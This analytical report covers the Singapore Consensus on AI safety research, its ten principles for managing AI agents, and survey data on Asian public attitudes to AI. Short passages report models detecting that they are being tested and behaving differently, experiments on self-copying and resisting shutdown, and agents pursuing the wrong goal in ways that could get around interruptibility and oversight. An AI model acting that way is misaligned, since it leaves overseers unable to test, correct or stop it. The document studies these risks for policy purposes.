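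The Singapore Consensus treats other catastrophic risks mainly as things to test for. It calls for research into whether AI systems have dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cyberattacks, and how inclined they are to use it. The contributors agree that catastrophic risks deserve research, but this doesn't show that they expect a catastrophe, because someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both support every research project on the list.

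The 2026 text is more alarming. Bengio and colleagues write that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years". They note that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models could help with such an attack.

Bengio and colleagues still say that current AI isn't capable enough to cause a loss of control. But they cite new experiments on some of the abilities an AI would need to do so, such as copying itself to other computers and resisting shutdown. They also report that scientists have credible fears that some AI systems could soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species. This might happen if people deliberately release highly autonomous agents.

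Their section on loss of control leaves out the 2025 passage on how much experts disagree, but this doesn't show that experts now agree. Bengio and colleagues describe assessing this risk as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

### What changed in 2026

Singapore held the second meeting because both AI and its misuse had advanced quickly. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* mentions AI-generated sexual content, scams and cyberattacks, as well as an expected rapid increase in agent use.

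The largest change to the structure is a fourth research area, societal resilience, which covers how society prepares for harm that safeguards fail to prevent. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA could make it harder to build a biological weapon even if an AI system had already explained how. Societal resilience was a short part of the monitoring section in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

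Sexual abuse material is one of the clearest cases of growing misuse. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. An increase that large usually means the starting number was small. Another figure they cite may be a better guide to the scale: 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

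Open-weight models also became more important because they had nearly caught up with the best closed models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that they are 3 to 12 months behind, depending on the ability. If a closed model becomes able to help with cyberattacks, society may have less than a year to prepare before anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

Testing has become less reliable because some models can now detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. When Apollo Research tested one of Anthropic's Claude models, the model so often said it was being tested that Apollo concluded the results weren't good evidence of how it would normally behave. AI companies also increasingly use AI internally to check other AI systems, and Bengio and colleagues worry that people may no longer understand how the checking works.

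The Singapore Consensus now includes a guide that sorts its research priorities into seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, child safety, mental health and loss of control. An official responsible for child safety can use it to find the relevant research without reading the whole report.

### Ten principles for managing AI agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report shifts the focus from what researchers should study to what companies should do now. It gives ten principles and draws on academic research, government guidance and the practices of AI developers.

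| Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent gets only the tools and access its task requires |
| Traceable identity | People can tell which agent acted and on whose authority |
| Auditability | The system keeps records that are hard to alter unnoticed |
| Validated deployment | The developer tests the agent first and releases it in stages |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands deliberate attacks, including through its tools |
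| Multi-agent stability | Errors don't spread and grow as agents interact |
| Runtime assurance | The system detects and contains unexpected behaviour as it happens |
| Interruptibility | People can stop the agent and, where possible, undo its actions |
| Legibility | People can understand what the agent is doing |
| Human oversight | People supervise the agent and can step in |

The principles address harm at different points. In the Singaporean and South Korean test of data leaks, an agent had to email a meeting summary to another company without revealing that its own company might sue. Under least privilege, the agent wouldn't have access to the note about the lawsuit. Interruptibility would help only if somebody noticed the mistake before the agent sent the email. Auditability would help the company find out afterwards what had happened.

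Several principles resemble Singapore's own framework for agents, which also recommends testing, human approval and limits on access. IMDA wrote that framework, and one of its officials sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Consensus, so the similarity isn't independent support for the framework. The companion report also uses the framework as a source, alongside guidance from China, the United States and the European Union.

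Bengio and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. Practices for single agents are better developed than those for groups of agents, and there is little guidance on self-improving agents or on how to retire an agent safely.

The companion report covers agents that malfunction or that someone has hacked or misused. It deliberately leaves out agents that work exactly as built but effectively pursue the wrong goal. This is the most important omission, because such agents are one of the main scenarios behind fears of losing control, and a company could follow all ten principles and still be exposed to that risk. Interruptibility and human oversight would help here too, unless the agent was capable enough to get around them.

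### How much did they really agree on?

The Consensus avoids the questions on which governments disagree most. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that it intentionally leaves out politics. It doesn't consider whether governments should license powerful models, who should pay for damage or whether companies should slow down. This probably made agreement easier, so the Consensus doesn't show that the divisions in Paris were less serious than they appeared. For example, countries can support the same research on off-switches and still disagree about who should be able to use them.

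Song and colleagues accept that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. Bengio and colleagues go further and say that developers could have prevented some prominent incidents of the past year with methods researchers had known for years, but that market incentives were too weak to make them do so. If they are right, more research of the kind the Consensus recommends would not have prevented those incidents, but rules, liability or customer pressure might have.

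The Consensus also does little to rank the research. The Singapore Conference on AI's web page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describes identifying and prioritising research areas as a key goal. The 2025 text identifies dozens of areas but doesn't rank them by importance. The 2026 text selects some that have become more urgent, though Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors disagree about how to prioritise them. A funder with $10 million would learn which projects are respectable but not which to choose. However, a ranking might have split the group, and a broad list still helps people new to the field.

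The participants' agreement is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark were already among the best-known scientists warning about extreme risks from AI, and people who accept an invitation to a conference on AI safety probably take the subject more seriously than most researchers do. The agreement between Chinese and American participants is more informative, because their countries are rivals and their governments often disagree about technology.

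The absence of institutions from the larger neighbours matters because Singapore presents the Consensus as useful to them. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA officials, argues that the Consensus gives ASEAN countries a common language for coordinating research and regulation. The officials point out that Singapore also brings the region's views into AI safety in other ways, such as its red teaming challenges. Those challenges let Indonesians or Vietnamese help test AI systems, but don't give them a say in which research comes first. A group from Jakarta or Hanoi might have put more weight on scams or on safety in local languages.

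Bengio and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that the contributors wrote in English, represented only some parts of the world and were discussing a technology that an estimated 6.8 billion people don't use. Teo also asked for wider participation in May 2026, although mainly on behalf of small countries like Singapore that use AI built elsewhere.

### Has anyone used it?

The Consensus doesn't bind anyone and has no budget of its own, so its influence depends on whether governments, companies and funders choose to act on it. Singapore clearly promotes it, but there is little evidence so far that anyone has changed their plans because of it.

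The most direct sign of interest from funders is in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026). Teo welcomed offers to fund research projects that the Consensus had prioritised, but didn't name the funders or the amounts. The offers show interest, but not that any grants were made.

Other funding matches the priorities but may not have resulted from them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* invites research on the risks of many AI agents interacting, which the companion report treats as a major gap. However, researchers were worried about these risks before the 2026 meeting, and the foundation had already published work on them. That work may instead have influenced the companion report, which cites some of it.

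The evidence on AI companies has the same problem. Their employees contributed to both texts, and the companion report describes safety practices that some developers already use. This shows that the companies influenced the Consensus, but it doesn't show that they changed their behaviour because of it. It would be better evidence if a company adopted a new test or published more information about accidents and cited the Consensus as a reason.

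Singapore's government has promoted the Consensus widely. MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026) includes the plan to announce the second meeting at that summit. Teo also praised the Consensus at a United Nations panel on science and AI governance, in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office*. For the 2026 meeting, the UN Development Programme worked with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* mentions the 2026 Consensus as background to Teo's speech in Geneva, but doesn't report that the UN adopted any of it.

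Similar ideas appear in Singapore's later diplomacy. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reports that Tan Kiat How, another official in the digital ministry, thinks countries with different rules can still cooperate on testing and reporting incidents. Singapore's October proposal for international incident reporting, which AsiaOne covered, uses aviation as its model, as the Consensus does. But comparisons with aviation are common in AI policy, so the resemblance only suggests a connection.

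Singapore has also begun to seek the kind of commitment the Consensus lacks. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed such a convention on 26 September 2026. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves most detailed duties to later agreements, like the UN's 1992 convention on climate change. A treaty of this kind on AI could make governments share information or pay for research. Governments would also have to answer political questions that the researchers in Singapore were able to leave out.

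## Does income explain the difference?

Income probably explains some of Singapore's lower excitement about AI, but it leaves a lot unexplained. People in richer countries tend to be less positive about AI, and Singaporeans are less excited than people in the three poorer neighbours that Ipsos surveys. But South Koreans are rich and enthusiastic, and Singaporeans are far keener on AI than Americans, whose income per head is about the same. Also, richer people within a country usually like AI more than poorer people do.

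### How could wealth make people less keen on AI?

People in a rich country may have more to lose from AI. If it can do an accountant's work cheaply, it threatens a well-paid accountant in Singapore but helps an Indonesian shopkeeper who could not afford to hire one.

Rich countries also have a larger share of jobs that are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do much of the work involved. Current systems are best at office work, which is more common in rich countries. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares several measures of exposure for American occupations. In the measures published since 2020, better-paid jobs tend to be more exposed.

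People in poorer countries may also expect more growth from AI. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found that those in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic effects. One suggested reason is that a poorer country can use AI to modernise its industries and make up for a shortage of skills. Experiments give this idea some support. In one with 5,000 call-centre workers, cited by Steele and Cruz, AI-written scripts raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14%, and less skilled workers gained more.

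Singaporeans' answers only partly fit this account. They are pessimistic about the job market, as it predicts. But they had high hopes for the economy in 2025, so low hopes for growth can't explain their lower excitement. Singaporean workers are also less likely than Malaysians, Indonesians or Thais to expect AI to replace their current job.

People in richer countries seem to worry less about losing their jobs to AI, although exposure alone would lead us to expect the opposite. The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026) reports a survey in which Gallup International, a network of polling firms, asked more than 60,000 people in 61 countries whether they worried that AI could replace their own job. The share who worried minus the share who didn't was +61 percentage points in the Philippines, +36 in Indonesia, +9 in Malaysia and +2 in Thailand, but −23 in Japan and −21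 in Australia. A Japanese office worker's job is probably more exposed than a Filipino farmer's, but losing it may do less harm if the worker has savings and unemployment insurance.

### What do studies of many countries find?

Most recent studies find that people in richer countries are less positive about AI. Across 37 countries, Steele and Cruz found that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks tended to be lower where senior professionals earned more (a correlation of −0.44). A linear relationship with pay accounts for about 19% of the variation in that share, and professional pay is only a rough substitute for income per head.

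Pay inequality was a better predictor. Steele and Cruz divided the salary of a junior professional by the minimum wage. This ratio had a correlation of 0.64 with optimism about AI, and accounts for about 41% of the variation in it. They suggest that people may be more hopeful where they expect AI to open up well-paid work to those now shut out of it. Both relationships remained statistically significant after they allowed for the share of people with higher education. The pay ratio is hard to apply to Singapore, which has no general minimum wage.

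*WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025), which used a 2023 survey of 31 countries, also found that people in countries with higher income per head were less willing to trust AI, less likely to say they understood it and less likely to expect it to change much. The same was true in better-educated countries, and people in more democratic countries had less positive views of AI. Richer countries tend to be better educated and more democratic, so the relationship with income may partly reflect education or democracy.

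In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) used a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries and confirmed that people in emerging economies accept and trust AI more. This difference shrank by 35 to 40% when they added a ten-point index of democracy. When they also allowed for GDP per head, age, education and knowledge of AI, the remaining difference was small or statistically insignificant.

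Democracy is unlikely to explain the contrast within Southeast Asia, because Singapore scores close to Indonesia and Thailand on the index. The effect is also small. In Kiss and Rosa-García's fullest analysis, a country five points higher on the index scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on scales from 1 to 7.

Knowledge of AI may matter more than income. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, people in emerging economies report having had more training in AI, and more benefits from AI, than people in advanced economies. Their enthusiasm may come as much from good experiences as from hope.

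Judging by the rest of the world, Singaporeans are more enthusiastic about AI than their income would predict. Economics Observatory calls Singapore an exception because it is wealthy but strongly optimistic. The United States has about the same income per head, but Singaporeans are almost twice as likely as Americans to be excited about AI products. If income had the same effect everywhere, it would explain why Singaporeans like AI less than Malaysians do, but not why they like it so much.

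### An older survey found the opposite

In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people in poorer countries were more likely to expect harm from AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that about 35% of people in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income countries expected AI to mostly harm people in their country. In Eastern Asia, which includes Japan and South Korea, 13% did.

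Income didn't predict attitudes well within Southeast Asia either. *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 50% of Vietnamese, 49% of Thais and 48% of Singaporeans expected AI to mostly help. These shares are nearly equal, although Singapore's income per head is more than ten times Thailand's. In Malaysia and Indonesia, more people expected harm than help.

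There are two plausible reasons why this differs so much from Ipsos' results. The poll described AI as "machines or robots that can think", and opinion may have changed after ChatGPT's release, when AI became an app on people's phones. Or the surveys may have reached different people. Online panels mostly miss poor and rural people, and if those people are less keen on AI, part of the relationship between income and attitudes in recent surveys comes from who is on the panels.

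### Testing the idea on eight Asian countries

The eight Asian countries in Ipsos' 2026 survey allow a simple test of whether income explains the difference. The table ranks them from richest to poorest, from most to least excited about AI, and from most to least nervous about it. For each country, *d* is the difference between its income rank and its rank for excitement or nervousness. South Korea and China have the same share of nervous people, so both are ranked 6.5 for nervousness.

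| Country | Income rank | Excited (%) | Rank | *d*² | Nervous (%) | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | 61 | 7 | 36 | 58 | 3 | 4 |
| Japan | 2 | 47 | 8 | 36 | 31 | 8 | 36 |
| South Korea | 3 | 74 | 5 | 4 | 40 | 6.5 | 12.25 |
| China | 4 | 83 | 1 | 9 | 40 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| Malaysia | 5 | 71 | 6 | 1 | 53 | 4 | 1 |
| Thailand | 6 | 77 | 3 | 9 | 61 | 2 | 16 |
| Indonesia | 7 | 76 | 4 | 9 | 43 | 5 | 4 |
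| India | 8 | 79 | 2 | 36 | 63 | 1 | 49 |
| Total | | | | 140 | | | 128.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of countries. With eight countries, the denominator is 8 × 63 = 504.

- Income and excitement: 1 − (6 × 140)/504 = −0.67
- Income and nervousness: 1 − (6 × 128.5)/504 = −0.53

The first result, that people in richer countries are less excited about AI, fits the income explanation. But they are also less nervous about it, which doesn't fit, because they should be more nervous if they had more to fear from AI.

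With only eight countries, neither result is strong evidence. If income and excitement were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.67 in either direction would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The income ranking is also partly uncertain, because Japan and South Korea have almost the same income per head, as do China and Malaysia. Swapping the order within one or both pairs moves the correlation for excitement to between −0.60 and −0.79.

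Part of the correlation between income and excitement comes from Singapore itself, which is a problem if we want to use income to explain Singapore. Among the other seven countries, the correlation is −0.54. Excluding Japan as well weakens it to −0.26.

Both negative correlations could also arise if people in poorer countries agree with statements more readily (acquiescence). Net excitement is less affected by this bias, and its rank correlation with income is only about −0.17, after a small correction for ties. Net excitement is +43 in China, +34 in South Korea, +33 in Indonesia, +18 in Malaysia, +16 in India, Thailand and Japan, and +3 in Singapore.

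Richer Asian publics aren't always less excited about AI, since South Korea is an exception. But eight countries are too few to estimate how much income matters or to separate it from other things that vary with it, such as the age of the population. AI use is another possible cause. Economics Observatory puts it at over 60% in Singapore, so an apparent effect of income could come from wider experience with the technology.

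### Could income account for the gap in Southeast Asia?

The income explanation fits better within Southeast Asia. Over the four surveys from 2023 to 2026, the average share of respondents excited about AI was 78% in Thailand, 77% in Indonesia, 72.5% in Malaysia and 64% in Singapore. Malaysia is richer than Thailand and Indonesia and less excited, as we would expect if income mattered. Both gaps are slightly larger than chance would explain.

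We can use Malaysia and Indonesia to estimate Singapore's excited share from its income. Malaysia's income per head is about 2.7 times Indonesia's, or 1.4 doublings, and its excited share is about 4 points lower, or about 3 points per doubling. Singapore's income is another 2.7 doublings above Malaysia's, so its excited share should be 8 points lower than Malaysia's, almost exactly the actual gap.

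The close match is partly luck. If we use Thailand instead of Indonesia, the effect is about 7.5 points per doubling, and we would expect Singapore to be 20 points below Malaysia. Both calculations also assume that every doubling of income has the same effect, whether from $5,000 to $10,000 or from $40,000 to $80,000. Income could therefore explain the whole gap between Singapore and Malaysia, but these figures don't show that it does.

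### South Korea and Japan are hard to explain

South Korea and Japan have similar incomes, but 74% of South Koreans are excited about AI products, compared with 47% of Japanese. This 27-point gap is larger than the gap between Singapore and any of its three neighbours in the survey. Something other than income could therefore also explain why Singapore differs from its neighbours.

South Koreans are more excited about AI than Malaysians, who have about a third of their income. The 3-point difference is within the margin of error, but if excitement fell as income rose, South Koreans would be clearly less excited. Hopes for the job market don't explain their enthusiasm either, since South Koreans are even more pessimistic about it than Singaporeans.

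A differently worded survey also suggests that South Korean enthusiasm is real. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*, while the median across the countries was 34%, according to Pew's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025). A tendency to agree with statements can't explain this, because respondents had to choose between the options.

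Japan is rich and its public shows little excitement about AI, but the Japanese are also the least nervous of the eight publics, so Japan is weaker support for the income explanation than it first appears. The shares of Japanese respondents who said they were excited and nervous add up to only 78%, so at least 22% agreed with neither statement. Many Japanese may have no strong feelings about AI, or may be reluctant to express them in a survey, which could also explain their low figure in ADP's survey. Their net excitement is the same as that of Indians and Thais, so describing Japan as simply more wary is misleading.

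Singapore is therefore unusual even among rich Asian countries. Unlike Japan, it has a fairly modest share of people who are excited about AI and a high share who are nervous about it. Its net excitement is 13 points below Japan's and 31 points below South Korea's.

### Within countries, richer people are keener

Surveys suggest that richer people are less wary of AI than poorer people in the same country, the opposite of what we would expect if wealth itself made people wary. Ipsos finds that higher-income people are the least nervous about AI and the most positive. Gallup International's survey found more worry about jobs among people with lower incomes and less education, according to The Star.

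The same is true within Singapore. In *Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in Singapore*, Cayabyab and Trajano (2026) found that people with higher incomes and people with more education supported AI research and development more strongly. Better-educated people also supported the use of AI more. Both groups favoured regulation more, so their support for AI doesn't mean they want companies to be unregulated.

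In an earlier report on the same RSIS survey, Trajano and colleagues found that richer and better-educated Singaporeans were more likely to recognise AI's benefits, and that education was also the strongest factor in recognising its potential for harm. A lawyer who uses AI every week may know both how much time it saves and how convincingly it can invent a court case. More education could therefore make Singaporeans more aware of risk without making them oppose AI.

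Better-paid jobs are generally more exposed to AI, but the people likely to hold them are the least nervous about it. This counts against the idea that people dislike AI because it threatens good jobs. These workers may expect AI to make them more productive, or trust themselves to find other work if it doesn't.

### Why can countries and individuals show opposite patterns?

A relationship between countries' averages need not hold for the people in them, and assuming that it must is called the ecological fallacy. Take two hypothetical countries in which the better-off are always 15 points more excited than the rest:

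| | Poorer country | Richer country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are better-off | 20% | 80% |
| Excited, among the better-off | 85% | 65% |
| Excited, among everyone else | 70% | 50% |
| Excited, whole country | 73% | 62% |

The richer country is 11 points less excited overall, even though better-off people are more excited than others in both countries. Something about the richer country, perhaps weaker economic growth, gloomier news or a more competitive job market, lowers excitement by 20 points in both income groups. That drop outweighs the effect of having more better-off people.

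Income can therefore be related to attitudes across countries without being related to them across individuals. A higher salary doesn't seem to make a person less excited about AI, but living in a rich country might, if it changes what everyone expects from new technology. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of 24 countries, similarly found that a country's average is a poor guide to how receptive its people are. It also found that optimism about science and technology in general was the best predictor of whether people thought AI was good for humanity.

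If better-off people within a country are keener on AI, online panels will overstate excitement about it, and more so in Indonesia than in Singapore, where most people are already urban and online. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 53% of Southeast Asians with higher education expected AI to mostly help, compared with 26% of those with only primary education.

If Ipsos' panels represent 60% of adults, as in the earlier illustration, a divide as wide as the one in the World Risk Poll could remove Singapore's gap with Malaysia but not its gap with Indonesia. For the gap to disappear, people outside the panels would have to be 25 points less excited in Malaysia and about 37 points less excited in Indonesia. The true bias is probably smaller than that divide suggests, because not everyone outside the panels has only a primary education.

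### Do countries want to protect the status quo or change it?

Another explanation, from Ipsos, is that attitudes to AI depend on whether people in a country want to protect the status quo or change it. This overlaps with income, since people in rich countries usually have more to protect. But people can still be impatient for change in a rich country or attached to their way of life in a poor one.

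The idea could explain why Japan and South Korea differ so much, if South Koreans are more eager for change. It could also explain why some Singaporeans think AI is worth having without finding it exciting. People who are fairly content with their lives may accept that a technology is useful but not look forward to the disruption it will bring.

This explanation is weak because it is easy to fit to any result. If we infer from South Koreans' excitement about AI that they want change, we can't then use that desire to explain their excitement. The explanation also fits poorly with the pattern within countries. Richer people benefit most from things as they are, so they should be the most protective of them, but they are the most positive about AI. The explanation might still work for a national mood that rich and poor share.

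Pollsters could test this explanation by asking people, before mentioning AI, how much they want their country to change. If it is right, the answers should predict excitement about AI among countries with similar incomes, and Singaporeans should want less change than South Koreans do.

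## Does trust in a capable state explain it?

Trust in government doesn't explain why Singaporeans are less excited about AI than their neighbours. They trust their government to regulate AI more than Malaysians, Indonesians or Thais do, and people in more trusting countries tend to be more excited about AI, so Singaporeans should be the most excited of the four. Trust may help explain why Singaporeans are much more excited than Americans or Australians, but the evidence for that is thin. State capacity explains what Singapore's government has done about AI better than it explains how the public feels.

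### Many Singaporeans are both trusting and nervous

In 2025, Ipsos found that 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the highest share in the survey. Another 14% did not, and the rest didn't know. Stanford HAI reports the same results for Singapore, its three neighbours and the United States.

| % who agree, 2025 | Singapore | Malaysia | Indonesia | Thailand | United States | 30-country average |
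|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the government to regulate AI responsibly | 81 | 73 | 76 | 70 | 31 | 54 |
| I trust companies that use AI to protect my personal data | 64 | 62 | 72 | 70 | 33 | 48 |
| I trust AI not to discriminate against any group | 70 | 71 | 78 | 78 | 37 | 54 |
| I trust people not to discriminate against any group | 71 | 62 | 67 | 68 | 33 | 45 |

That year, 58% of Singaporeans also said AI products made them nervous. The two shares add up to 139%, so at least 39% must have been both trusting and nervous. *Attitude Toward AI Use*, an article from the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants, calls this combination the "Singapore enigma".

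People can trust the government to regulate AI and still be nervous about AI products, partly because regulation can't remove everything that worries them. Scammers ignore the rules, and an employer who replaces staff with AI may be acting legally. Blackbox Research found in 2026 that 64% of Singaporeans trusted the government to support workers through the transition to AI, compared with the 81% who had trusted it to regulate AI a year earlier.

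### Does distrust make people nervous?

Ipsos suggested that low trust in government could partly explain nervousness in the United States, where 31% trusted the government to regulate AI and 64% were nervous. Canada (40% and 64%) and Britain (39% and 61%) look similar.

The pattern does not hold elsewhere. Only 32% of people in Japan trusted their government on AI, but Japan also had the smallest share who were nervous, at 29%. In Chile, both trust (67%) and nervousness (60%) were high. Across 31 countries, including New Zealand, the correlation between trust and nervousness is about 0.02, and without Japan it is still only −0.16. Singapore is therefore not much of an exception, since the two are hardly related across countries.

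Acquiescence could be cancelling out a real negative correlation. It raises both shares, so if it is more common in some countries than in others, it pushes the correlation upwards.

Pew Research Center's 2025 survey is less prone to this problem because respondents had to choose between options. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *How People Around the World View AI* that in 19 of 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was 35 points in Greece (51% against 16%) but only 12 in Indonesia (81% against 69%).

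Ipsos' idea therefore has some support in data on individuals, though the direction of cause and effect is unclear. Trust in the state may make people less worried about AI, or people who like AI may think it needs little control and that any government could manage it.

### Trust predicts excitement, but not in Singapore's case

Trust is much more strongly correlated with excitement, at about 0.71 across the same 31 countries. We can fit a straight line to the data and compare the actual share of people who are excited with the share predicted from trust.

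| 2025 | Trust (%) | Predicted excited (%) | Actual excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81 | 73 | 67 |
| Malaysia | 73 | 67 | 77 |
| Indonesia | 76 | 70 | 80 |
| Thailand | 70 | 65 | 79 |

Differences in trust predict that Singaporeans would be about 6 points more excited than Malaysians, but they were 10 points less excited. Taking trust into account therefore makes the gap with Malaysia harder to explain.

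Trust seems more likely to explain Singapore's gap with the West. Ipsos' survey covered 16 other rich countries: ten in western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. On average, 45% of people in these countries trusted their government on AI and 42% were excited about AI, both far below Singapore's figures. However, the correlation between trust and excitement across the 16 countries is only about 0.2. South Koreans were slightly more excited than Singaporeans, although only 46% trusted their government on AI.

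Much of the worldwide relationship probably comes from poorer countries, where people tend to be both more trusting and more excited. Edelman (2026), a yearly survey by a public relations firm, also finds that trust in institutions is growing in developing countries and stagnating in developed ones. Singapore is one of the few rich countries with high trust, so we can't tell from these data whether trust makes it keener than the others.

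### How capable are the six governments?

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators score government effectiveness on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5, with the world average near 0. The score combines the views of experts, businesses and households on public services, the civil service and policymaking. In the early 2020s Singapore scored above 2, at or near the top of the world. Malaysia scored about 1, and Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines all scored between 0 and roughly 0.6.

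These scores are a poor guide to how much people trust their government on AI. Indonesia's government scores far below Singapore's, but trust there is only 5 points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. Japan's government scores well above Malaysia's, yet Malaysians are more than twice as likely as Japanese people to trust their government on AI. People may judge their government by whether it is improving, or by what they expect of it, rather than by comparing it with others.

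Capacity does help explain what the governments have done. Singapore could turn an existing research centre into an AI safety institute because it already had the scientists and the money. Malaysia, the next most effective of the six, will host the regional safety network. Vietnam fits less well, since it passed the region's first general AI law even though its government effectiveness score is close to the Philippines'. But passing a law takes less capacity than testing AI systems, and Vietnam's capacity will matter more when it has to enforce the law.

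Capacity alone doesn't explain Singapore's interest in frontier AI. A government with skilled officials could have assigned them all to scams and faulty chatbots, and most of Singapore's work has been on problems like these. Its leaders had to decide that the risk of losing control of AI was also worth some of the officials' time.

### Whom do Singaporeans trust on AI?

Singaporeans trust institutions at home much more than those abroad. RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025) reports a national online survey in which participants trusted Singapore's government, universities and military to oversee AI but had little confidence in international organisations, the United States and China.

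This pattern is not specific to AI. Campaign Asia's *Foreign companies lose trust edge as APAC turns inward, Edelman finds* reports that Singaporeans trust domestic companies more than foreign ones by 28 points, compared with gaps of 18 points in Malaysia and 14 in Thailand. MIT Center for International Studies' *When Singapore starts to worry about Washington* describes a regional survey of professionals in which the share of Singapore's respondents who distrust the United States rose from 47.2% in 2025 to 62.6% in 2026.

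Poushter and colleagues found that 74% of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but majorities also trusted China (64%), the European Union (58%) and the United States (54%). Singaporeans, by contrast, had low trust in foreign powers, which suggests that their high trust in their own government is not just a habit of giving positive answers. The Ipsos figures also support this, since Singaporeans were 17 points more likely to trust their government to regulate AI than to trust companies with their data, whereas Thais trusted both equally.

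RSIS's low figure for international organisations is awkward for Singapore's diplomacy, which relies heavily on the United Nations and on joint research priorities. But it doesn't show that the public opposes this work, since someone may doubt that the UN can control AI and still want Singapore to help write the rules.

Singaporeans also support regulation itself. Using a survey from May 2024, Cayabyab and Trajano found that older people supported AI regulation more strongly, although they used AI less. The people who scored highest on a questionnaire about their own ethical awareness also showed more support for regulation, AI research and AI use. Respondents rated their own ethics, so part of this result could come from people who tend to give approving answers. Still, it suggests that many Singaporeans see regulation as part of using AI well rather than as a way to stop it.

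In a newer survey, Ipsos and Google made people choose whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect affected industries through regulation. Stanford HAI reports that 53% of Singaporeans chose advancing these fields and 47% chose protecting industries, compared with 58% and 41% worldwide. So trust in the government doesn't make Singaporeans think its rules are unnecessary.

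### Do people say what they really think?

High trust could partly reflect caution about criticising the government. Vietnam's one-party state jails critics, Thailand jails people for insulting the monarchy, and Singapore's ministers can order corrections to online statements they consider false. Some respondents may not want to tell a stranger that they distrust the authorities, even on a fairly safe subject like AI regulation.

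Hidden distrust alone could explain Singapore's lead over the 54% average only if a third of the people who said they trusted the government (27 of 81 points) actually didn't. That seems unlikely in an anonymous online survey. Singaporeans also gave Edelman some unflattering answers. *77% of S'poreans trust government to do what is right* (Ang, 2024) reports that half thought regulators didn't understand emerging technologies well enough. Malay Mail reports that more people thought innovation was poorly managed (28%) than well managed (24%).

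Indonesia offers an indirect check, because Pew interviewed people there face to face and Ipsos surveyed them online. If Indonesians were afraid to criticise the government, we might expect them to express more trust to an interviewer than in an online survey. The results were almost the same, at 74% and 76%. The match may be partly luck, since the two surveys differ by 24 points in Canada and 28 in Argentina. Pew did not survey Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand.

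Researchers could test this more directly with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "I trust the government to regulate AI responsibly". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.8, the difference suggests that about 70% agree with the extra statement, and nobody has to reveal their own answer. If 81% agreed when asked directly, about 11 points of that trust might be insincere. The method needs large samples, roughly 3,000 people in each half for a margin of error of 5 points if the standard deviation of the answers is about 1.

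### Testing three accounts of trust and worry

Trust in government could relate to worry about AI in at least three ways. A capable state may reassure people, so that they worry less. A capable state that talks openly about risk may instead make worry seem reasonable, so that people worry more without losing trust. Or people's trust in government may be general and have little to do with their views on AI.

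| Account | Singapore | Indonesia | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state reassures people | Should be the least nervous of the three: **wrong** | Should be more nervous than Singapore: **wrong** | Should be the most nervous: **level with Singapore** |
| The state makes worry respectable | Should be trusting and nervous: **right** | Should be less nervous than Singapore: **right in Ipsos' survey** | Should be less nervous than Singapore: **wrong** |
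| Trust is general | Trust on AI should match trust in government: **roughly right** | People should trust the government on AI even if they know little about it: **right** | Trust on AI should match general trust: **roughly right** |

**Reassurance** fits the evidence worst. Singapore has the most effective government and the most trusting public, so its people should be the calmest, but they are as nervous as Thais and much more nervous than Indonesians. Trust may still make Singaporeans less nervous than they would otherwise be, and a survey could test this by comparing trusting and distrusting Singaporeans of similar age and education. But this can't explain why Singaporeans are more nervous than Indonesians, who are almost as trusting.

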